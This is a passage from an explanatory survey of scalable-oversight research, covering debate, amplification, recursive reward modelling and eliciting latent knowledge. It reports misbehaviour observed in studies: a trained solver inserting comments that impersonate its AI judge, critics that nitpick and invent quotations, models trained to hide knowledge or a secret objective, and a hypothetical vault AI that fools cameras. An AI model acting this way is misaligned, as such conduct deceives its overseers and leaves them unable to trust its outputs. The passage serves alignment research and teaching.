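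*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, using weaker language models in place of human judges. On these tasks the judge could see the whole problem but was less capable than the debaters. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

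Hidden text makes such a difference because it lets the honest debater show the judge decisive evidence. As with pixels in the digit game, debaters can be selective about which program-checked quotations they show, but they can't invent them. Two debaters searching a story for quotations will often find the passage that settles the question, and then the judge hardly needs to follow an argument. An AI system that out-thinks its overseer may have no such evidence to reveal, because the judge could already have all of it and still not see what it implies. Success with hidden text is therefore only weak evidence about whether debate works in this second case, which is the one it was invented for.

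### A second opinion

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, hid nothing from the judge and used a fairer baseline. One model, the proposer, solved a programming or logic problem. The same model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The baseline was consultancy, in which there was no critic and the proposer defended its own solution rather than an assigned one.

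The results are in macro-F1, the average of the judge's scores for identifying correct solutions and for identifying wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because the judge never catches a wrong one.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
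| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes are small enough to be chance. In the three successful pairings, the gain came mostly from judges approving wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Approving fewer wrong solutions is valuable for training, where approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

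Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in the successful pairings and failed in the others: the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. With only five pairings, other explanations remain possible. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post the same researchers updated in June 2026 with a mathematics test, describes the condition more simply, as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

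Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first response, which gave the judges a competent second opinion. This is good news for a developer who wants an inexpensive way to catch errors, but it is a problem for the theory, because the theorem's power comes from long exchanges.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) examined the long-standing concern about belief bias in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, and balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims, without any hidden text, in three turns each of at most 100 words.

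People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a separate group that used consultancy, accuracy stayed about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The improvement suggests that debate can move people away from mistaken beliefs, but the debate group started well below chance and ended less than eight points above it. The study's 507 participants were also spread over five experiments, so each group was fairly small. Combining several people's votes worked a little better, and in one analysis that gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

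The results for AI judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% correct after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had much less room to improve than the human participants. Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to start with a false belief. Of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2% correct after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Whether debate corrects a mistaken AI judge seems to depend on the model, which is a problem for replacing human judges with AI.

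### Training on debates

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most of the experiments above tested models that had never been trained to debate. A judge's accuracy in such a debate is weak evidence of what would happen after thousands of rounds in which the debaters learn what that judge rewards. Arnesen, Rein and Michael did train debaters on the hidden-text questions, and the judge became more accurate. Their debaters had to defend whichever answer they were assigned.

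*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, as in Constitutional AI. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that tried to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured it, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

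The baseline solver soon learned to fool the judge. One trick was to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained some such impersonation. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap:

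$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6} \approx 0.45.$$

Debate's two-point improvement over the baseline's peak is modest, and it comes from four debate runs and three baseline runs. It matters more that debate's accuracy did not decline later, because on tasks without an answer key, developers would not know when accuracy had peaked and so could not stop there.

The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques, which convinced the judge regardless of their content, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers had to keep critiques between 50 and 150 words, at the risk of cutting off explanations that a judge might need. Even then the critic nitpicked and used bold type and capital letters. The researchers had told it to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, so it learned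 to attack them all. When they weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning, the critic invented quotations.

In a blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter, because a developer would release the model to write solutions and discard the critiques, which exist only to make the reward more accurate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as hard as possible, but admit that their critic fell short of a good lawyer.

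This is a reasonable way to train a solver, but it relies on a weaker assumption than the one Irving and colleagues made in 2018. They hoped that both debaters would do best by telling the truth, while the DeepMind experiment needed only that an opponent make it harder for the solver to cheat. One of its side experiments comes closer to the original claim. When the researchers rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, the critic was slow to learn how to persuade the judge, even though the same model could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

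Kenton and colleagues also describe an experiment by another group, who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models and problems differed, so the results may disagree because of details such as the word limits. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them.

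### Debates that last

The debates in these experiments were short. DeepMind's main comparison used one solution and one critique. Adding a reply from the solver did not help with the normal judge, but with the weakened judge it kept the verdicts more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy. Further rounds may therefore help more in training than Elasky and colleagues found with untrained debaters, at least when the judge cannot solve the problem alone.

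Irving, who now runs research at an organisation called Resolution, doubts that current experiments test debate under the conditions that matter. People can argue for hours, with dozens or hundreds of points on each side. He told 80,000 Hours that current models manage only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops and the debate breaks down. He expects that a superintelligent system would not have this problem.

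An error is hard to hide from both debaters in an argument of only one or two turns, so these tests barely test for the weakness that stopped Barnes's team. Models that can sustain a long debate will make it possible to test the 2018 proposal properly, but they will also be better at producing obfuscated arguments.

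## Amplification: tested in parts, then absorbed

In amplification, a person works out an answer with copies of an AI system as assistants, rather than judging a debate. A new system then learns to imitate what they produce together. Christiano named the method iterated distillation and amplification. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tried versions of it on small puzzles and whole novels, and with teams of people, but each test left out something the safety argument needs.

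### One question, two rounds

Each round has two steps. In the amplification step, a person receives a question that is too hard to answer directly, splits it into easier ones, gives each of these to a copy of the current model and combines the replies. In the distillation step, a new model trains on many such questions and answers until it can give the combined answer by itself. The new model then becomes the assistant for the next round. In the notation of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ is a person answering with access to model $M$, so each round aims for

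$$M_{n+1} \approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_n).$$

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. One person's snap judgment could be badly wrong, and waiting to see how a finished system performs would take about ten years.

Suppose the first model, $M_0$, can answer only narrow questions, such as how long the night bus takes from one suburb to the hospital. A planner wants to know how well the first design serves nurses on late shifts. She asks copies of $M_0$ about ten routes, decides that reliability matters more than speed at that hour, and writes an answer. After training on many examples like this, $M_1$ can assess on its own how well a design serves a given group.

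In the second round, the planner asks copies of $M_1$ how well each design serves groups such as nurses and students, and about its costs and risks. She weighs their replies and picks a design. $M_2$ learns to make that kind of choice directly. If every answer draws on ten simpler ones, an answer from $M_2$ stands in for about a hundred narrow answers, and an answer from the model trained in the sixth round would stand in for about a million.

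AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, learned in a similar way. It searched ahead to find better moves than its neural network would have picked, then trained the network to pick those moves without searching. The rules of the game determined whether AlphaZero had won, but amplification has no outside score, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how people split the questions and combine the replies, including value judgments like the planner's view of reliability.

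The method can work only if hard questions break down into easier ones. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that the breakdown doesn't have to be efficient, since a team of copies that does only slightly better than a single copy still gives the next model something to learn. The copies can also work one after another, without the rivalries of a human team.

Amplification also requires that errors not build up. If an answer depends on five others, each of which is right 98% of the time, all five will be right about 90% of the time. If the next round depends on five answers of that quality, the figure falls to 60%, and after a third round it falls to 8%. The person can limit the damage by asking the same question in different ways and rejecting answers that conflict, but some errors will look consistent. Obfuscated arguments, the problem that stopped Barnes's team, threaten amplification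 for the same reason.

### Puzzles that a program could split

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model sees a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and has to say where an item ends up after many applications of the rule. Looking up a single application is easy. To find the result of 20 applications, one can ask for the result of 10, then ask for the result of 10 more from there:

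$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)).$$

The model therefore learned two and three applications first, used those to learn four to seven, and eventually reached 63.

A short program took the person's place and split the questions. A second neural network learned to imitate the program, so the researchers had to run the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle. They also trained a comparison model directly on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification worked without the correct answers to the full questions, and it needed only modestly more training steps and about twice the computing per question.

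The model was always less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team did slightly worse on each harder level than the model had done on the level below. These losses were small enough for learning to continue, so the experiment showed that the loop can be stable when questions are split perfectly. Christiano and colleagues had replaced the person with a program, and they acknowledged that the experiment therefore did not show whether people can split real questions.

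### Judges who could read 650 characters

Ought, a research nonprofit, set out to test that missing part with people. It studied factored cognition, which means dividing the thinking behind a hard question into small pieces so that people who don't know the big picture can supervise each one (Ought, 2018).

At first, participants used this method to produce answers, but any interesting task required an enormous tree of subtasks. In March 2019 Ought switched to having participants judge answers instead, since checking is often easier than solving, as with Sudoku. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest and the other tried to trick the judge, but neither could fake a quotation. The judge could ask up to six questions,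 and each question started a new game in which a different judge chose between the experts' replies.

Ought expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but many participants found tactics that suited only these rules and reviews. One game ran for more than two months, with 22 people working on 195 assignments, and still had no answer. Ought then let the two experts agree to dispute a single branch of the tree, which made the game much more like debate. In October 2019, Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to be reliable.

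The next experiment used much smaller trees. Ought (2020) had experts make claims, roughly half of them true, about Roger Ebert's film reviews and support each claim with a short argument and quotations. Other experts picked quotations to rebut it. Each participant saw one step of an argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold, and a claim counted as true only if every step passed.

With two-layer arguments, this procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Its accuracy was 69%, while calling every claim false would have scored 51%. But the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, and a different choice lowered accuracy to 55%. Participants disagreed widely about the same steps, so the result depended heavily on how the researchers combined the participants' estimates.

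Some of the mistakes came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that Ebert meant immature adults, but no short quotation did. Other problems divide more easily. *Solving math problems by relay*, about a separate experiment inspired by factored cognition, describes a problem about primes that needed a fast primality test. Someone could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

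Ought stopped the experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, a tool that first helped forecasters and later helped researchers search and interpret scientific papers. Its staff later said that building a product gave them better feedback than they would otherwise have had. Automating the old experiments was also not yet practical. A system Ought built on GPT-2 could split compound questions and look up the parts on Google, but it answered only about 30% of the questions correctly.

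A reader of the announcement by Owain Evans, one of the researchers, later asked whether this was Ought's last word on the experiments and what it meant for the approach. The results gave plenty of reasons to expect difficulty but do not support a firm answer, because every failure could be blamed on small trees, unclear instructions or inexperienced participants. Larger trees, which took months, might have settled the matter.

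### Summarising a novel

By 2021, language models could do some of the work. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels section by section. A program cut each book into sections, the model summarised each one, and the program joined the summaries and passed them back to the model. If each pass cut the text to a tenth, a 200,000-word novel would shrink to 20,000 words, then 2,000, then 200.

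People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, as in ordinary RLHF, but they read only the text for one step. If they had needed to read the whole book, each training example would have cost more than 50 times as much.

For the final test, pairs of labellers did read entire books. The books were 40 popular titles published in 2020, too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. The labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, and human-written summaries sometimes received the same scores. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than human-written ones, and many read like a list of events.

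The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries from any single step, because errors accumulated from one step to the next. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model had only a short passage and reported a marriage proposal. Labellers judged each summary only against the text they were given, so a labeller at the next step would have had no reason to object. Wu and colleagues also worried that the method would miss themes such as slowly growing resentment, where each detail is too minor to be included in the first summary.

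Training on all levels did no better than training on the first 10 to 13 sections of each book and the summary that combined them. The last version trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected that compounding errors made the higher levels hard to learn.

This is better evidence about the build-up of errors than the puzzles gave, because the text was messy and independent readers knew the whole book. It suggests that errors do build up, but not enough to make the summaries useless. The experiment provides little evidence about how well people can split questions, since a fixed program did the splitting. Wu and colleagues also skipped the final distillation, which would have trained one model to summarize a book directly, because that model would have needed to take in far more text at once than GPT-3 could. Later models can read a whole novel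 at once, so developers no longer need to divide this task.

### Help for the judge

Wu and colleagues also described their work as a form of recursive reward modelling, a proposal closely related to amplification. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out the method in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. It starts from the same reward models as RLHF, but when outcomes become too complex to rate unaided, agents from an earlier round of training assist the person giving the ratings. Someone rating a research report might have one agent check the statistics and another check the citations. The agent trained on those ratings could then help to evaluate something harder.

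In the 2018 version of amplification, the new model copies the team's answer. In recursive reward modelling, it is trained to produce answers that the assisted person rates highly. It may therefore find solutions that the team could not have produced, or ways to fool the team.

Leike and colleagues assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They noted that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer can be as hard as giving it, but thought that asking for an explanation would restore the advantage. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, adds that people also need some way to tell whether the agent and its reward model are deceptive.

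Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested one simple kind of help at OpenAI, where Leike had moved. They trained models to write summaries on a given topic and to criticise summaries. In one example, a model described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story took place in the video game Minecraft.

Labellers who could see the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone. In summaries that people had written to mislead, labellers with critiques found the planted flaw 50% more often. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. This is encouraging for recursive reward modelling, which needs assistants that keep up with the systems they help to judge.

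Saunders and colleagues then asked a model whether an answer contained a flaw and, separately, asked it to describe the flaw, and compared the results. The same model did both tasks, so the same information should have been available for each. But larger models showed no clear tendency to close the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them. A model may be able to detect that an answer is bad without giving the person anything to check.

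*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) moved this work to computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked critiques of the altered code. They also recorded whether each critique invented a bug or complained about something trivial, since a critique can identify a serious flaw and also make a false claim. The critics helped catch bugs, but as with the planted flaws in summaries, the test depended on people who already knew what the critiques should find.

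### Good parts, bad whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objected in 2018 that a system can be dangerous even if each of its parts is well-meaning. He adapted the philosopher John Searle's story of a man in a room who follows written rules for replying to messages in Chinese. The room gives sensible replies, but because the man doesn't understand Chinese, he can't make it order a dish he likes when the messages are about dinner.

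Yudkowsky imagined a vast number of assistants who each work for a day and can learn no more than algebra in that time. They could perhaps invent an advanced method for training neural networks by passing symbols around according to instructions, but none of them would know what the method was for, so their good intentions could not guide the work. If every assistant had to understand the work, the group might never invent the method.

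John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, later described a more specific failure. Somewhere in a large tree, an assistant ignores its question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the next assistant passes it on. A large enough tree would produce many such messages. Without anyone in the tree intending it, the ones most likely to be passed on would reach the top, whether or not they were true.

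Christiano replied that he had never assumed a system of aligned parts must be aligned. He thought misalignment comes from particular pressures in a system, such as training that rewards a model for fooling its judge. He planned to start with weak assistants that weren't misaligned, combine them in ways that made them more capable without causing misalignment, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning assistants could still carry out a harmful search together, and that the method would then have failed. He also accepted that no model would imitate people perfectly, and wanted the stronger combined team to inspect each new model for faults.

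This answers the claim that amplification rests on a simple logical mistake, but leaves open how anyone would recognise a safe way to combine the parts. Christiano thought much of the disagreement was about whether thinking can be split up, and hoped simple experiments would settle it. He also wrote in *Prize for probable problems*, where he invited arguments against his approach, that amplification might be doomed because some important parts of thinking were too big for it.

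None of the experiments tested for Yudkowsky's problem. The puzzle-solving model was too simple to pursue anything beyond the puzzle. Ought's dishonest expert was a person told to cheat, so the danger came from one known participant rather than from how the group worked together. Wu and colleagues found that mistakes at lower levels carried over to higher ones, but these were ordinary misreadings.

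### Splitting work without supervising it

Parts of amplification are still in use, though it is no longer a separate programme. The critic in DeepMind's 2026 debate training had much the same role as OpenAI's critic models. Prover-estimator debate relies on breaking claims into parts, and the small models that Guan and Hou trained were bad at this.

AI agents that hand parts of a job to copies of themselves are the most visible borrowing from amplification. A coding agent might have one copy find a bug, another fix it and a third write tests. This shows that dividing work can make AI systems more capable, which supports the first half of Christiano's argument, but it does not test whether dividing work keeps them safe. If the developer trains the agent on whether the finished program passes its tests, the agent is learning from an outside score, which amplification was meant to avoid. The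 model also chooses how to split the job, and no person has to understand the pieces.

In *My notes for managees at Ought*, Ought co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller contrasted training a system end to end with breaking its task into subtasks that people can understand, and described Elicit as a bet on the second approach. To find out whether a medical trial was double-blind, for instance, Elicit might check whether each paragraph mentions a placebo, and a person can verify every answer. A team of agents trained only on its final result is an end-to-end system, even if the agents divide the work.

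By this standard, the 2018 version of amplification also loses some of its protection. The distilled model answers in one step and, as Christiano and colleagues noted, may reach its answer in a completely different way from the team it learned from. People can inspect the pieces during training, but not when the finished model is in use.

A system of sub-agents could still provide a proper test. Researchers would have to keep the correct answers out of training, show the overseers only small pieces of the work, and instruct one of the copies to slip in a false answer, as Ought's dishonest expert did. They could then check the final answers against a key. To also address Yudkowsky's objection, they would need to do some runs in which every copy tried to help, and look for harmful results that no copy had intended.

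## Eliciting latent knowledge: experiments on easier versions of the problem

After exploring the obstacles to debate and amplification, Christiano concluded that the worst difficulties would remain even if both methods worked as intended, because an AI system could still act on facts that its overseers had no practical way to discover. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting those facts from the system. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI.

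### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that operates a vault full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose video they would approve of.

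Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. The search may therefore settle on a plan that ends with the diamond gone and its picture on a screen in front of the camera. The owners could install more cameras, but they would have to keep adding them as the search found plans that fooled the existing ones.

The predictor must have represented the screen somewhere in its calculations, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered adding a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" If the reporter answered honestly, people could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

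### Two reporters with the same score

People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer. For instance, they might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. They would then hope that the reporter also gives true answers in harder cases.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. Call the predictor's internal state $z$, the predicted video $v$ and the actions $a$. The "direct translator", $T(z)$, looks up what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. The "human simulator", $H(v,a)$, works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. The training labels $y$ come from people who saw exactly that, so

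$$y = H(v,a) \text{ in every case}, \qquad y = T(z) \text{ whenever the people are right.}$$

If the designers keep only cases where people are right, both reporters match every label, and their training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is identical. Their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" differ only where nobody can check:

| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In training? |
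|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake screen | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

Adding the third case to the training data would not help, because people would wrongly label it "yes". Such errors favour the human simulator, which predicts them too. With five errors among a thousand labels, the simulator would match all thousand and the direct translator only 995.

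### The builder and the breaker

ARC looked for a better training method by playing a game on paper. A builder proposes a strategy, and a breaker describes a situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder then has to argue that the situation makes no sense or that the strategy would work there, or else propose a new strategy.

In one round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what actually happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 will miss it, so a reporter that copies this observer will get the label wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more careful person who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter fits the labels as well as the direct translator does, but it would miss an attack based on physics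 that people don't know.

The builder then gives people AI assistants trained by debate or amplification, and the breaker grants that the assistants work perfectly. Training a network to predict something may still take less compute than training one to explain it. For example, a system that predicts how a protein folds may need much less than one that can also explain why. With the same compute, the predictor could have learned things that the assistants had not yet taught anyone.

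Other strategies penalise the human simulator for how it works. A penalty on complexity, for example, might favour the direct translator, because it needs only a mapping between the predictor's concepts and human ones, while the human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, the mapping could be more complex than the person's model.

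The human simulator seems to need the predictor to work out the whole video before it can answer, so the builder can also penalise a reporter for waiting that long. The breaker imagines a thief who first rigs the camera to show a diamond whatever happens, and only later steals the diamond or gives up. A dishonest reporter can say "yes" as soon as the camera is rigged, because that already determines what people will believe, while the direct translator has to wait to find out whether the diamond is stolen.

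ARC was looking for a strategy $S$ that would make this statement true:

$$\text{for every predictor } P \text{ that training might produce, } S \text{ gives an honest reporter.}$$

A single coherent example of a predictor $P$ refutes the statement, no matter how unlikely that predictor is. Experiments can also refute it, but they cannot confirm it, because they cover only predictors that someone has trained.

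Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared a method that worked on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. They also thought that existing models were too weak to show the problem clearly, and that they could work through many strategies on paper in the time it would take to test one. They still expected to run experiments eventually on a strategy that had survived the game. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

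The drawback is that the game rejects any method that could conceivably fail, including methods that would work on every network anyone actually builds. Christiano and colleagues themselves found it plausible that simple training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter.

### Prizes for surviving the game

In early 2022, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered outsiders $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that handled every counterexample found so far. Entrants had to describe a strategy but did not have to run it. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Most entries explored ideas that ARC had already considered.

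Sam Marks won a prize for the idea that training could penalise abrupt changes in a model's answers when almost nothing in the world has changed. For example, a thief might take one second to raise the fake screen, then half a second on the next attempt, then a quarter, until by the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of video. At that point, the human simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting that the diamond is safe.

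ARC replied that a predictor might store what it knows as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would barely change its internal state but would reverse the meaning, so the direct translator's answers would also change abruptly. A prize meant that refuting the proposal had required a new kind of counterexample, and ARC published counterexamples to all the main families of proposals.

### Searching for truth inside a model

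The first prominent experiment came from researchers who did not hold their method to the worst case. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in a model's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has three steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text with the answer "Yes" and another with the answer "No".
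2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the words themselves no longer separate the two groups.
3. Train a probe, a small function that turns the activations into a probability that the text is true.

Nobody tells the probe which texts are true. If it gives the "Yes" text probability $p^+$ and the "No" text $p^-$, its loss is

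$$L = \left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The unsupervised probes were right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. An unsupervised probe sorts texts into two groups without showing which group is true, so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment scored better.

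In a further experiment, each prompt began with questions answered wrongly, to mislead the models. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the result closest to ELK, because the activations still held correct answers that the model had stopped giving. It comes from a single model, since the prompts had little effect on most of the others.

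Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would satisfy their loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies it perfectly. Let $h$ be 1 if a question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ has a loss of

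$$\left[h-(1-(1-h))\right]^2 + \min(h,1-h)^2 = 0.$$

The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. Before the change, the probes could tell positive reviews from negative ones. Afterwards, their accuracy at this fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes perfectly separated the reviews ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

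The researchers next inserted a sentence saying that Alice, an expert, thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion and ignored the review. In a subtler version, the prompt described only Alice's general outlook, and almost half the probes still learned her opinion on the texts to which that outlook applied. These probes resemble the human simulator because they report what somebody believes.

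Contrast-consistent search therefore finds whatever is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method assumes knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. This was often true of the original datasets, which is why the method worked on them, but someone who did not know the answers could not tell whether it was true of a new dataset.

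### Models made to be wrong

In 2023 Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on prompts without Bob, where the models answered truthfully. A probe could fit those examples by tracking either the truth or what the model was about to say, so the researchers used prompts with Bob to find out which it had learned.

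The best probe mostly tracked the truth. It recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. As in ELK, the probe could have learned to report either of two sets of answers that agree in training and disagree later. The result is good evidence that probes sometimes learn the truthful set. But the untruthful answers followed a simple rule that the researchers had written, and the researchers did not test whether a probe would track the truth rather than the beliefs of a careful human.

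Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, studied a problem closer to the vault example. They built four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether an event happened. All the measurements can be positive either because the event happened or because something tampered with them. Their detection methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left much room for improvement. The researchers had written the tampering into the data, whereas the vault's AI would search for forms of tampering that people could not imagine.

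Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag when a model reaches its output in an unusual way, without anyone having to determine what is true. In normal cases, the video shows a diamond because there is a diamond. If the predictor produces the same picture by a different route, the detector should raise an alarm, even if nobody can say what is wrong. Mallen and colleagues tested such a detector on their quirky models, and it scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a model that switches its behaviour in response to a single name is probably an easy target.

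Work since 2025 has concentrated on models trained to conceal something. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. One model replied as if it knew the user was female, but denied knowing this when asked. The most effective way to elicit the secret was to write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue, which requires no access to its activations. In the same year, Anthropic researchers trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, and asked four teams to investigate it. Three found the objective.

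These are useful tests of auditing, but a person could understand each secret once it was revealed. *MechELK* (2026) combines several tools for reading and altering activations, and reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. Instead of using an external probe, *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona into the model to report on the model's internal state. Researchers can only score methods like these on questions whose answers they already know.

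*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) addresses the human simulator more directly. During training, the developers vary the capability of the evaluator the model answers to. In deployment, they ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would want. A model that has learned how answers change as evaluators improve might then tell the truth. It might instead simulate the best evaluator it has seen, and nobody could tell the difference on questions that evaluator could check.

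### From honest reports to better estimates

After the contest, ARC turned to mathematics. It described formalising the "presumption of independence" as central to its approach to ELK. The presumption is that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection. A heuristic argument uses such assumptions to reach an estimate without a proof, and the estimate can change when people find new arguments.

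ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore $10^{-18}$. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately, with about three million trials in all, while waiting for a catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$ trials. If the three failures turn out to have a common cause, the estimate has to change.

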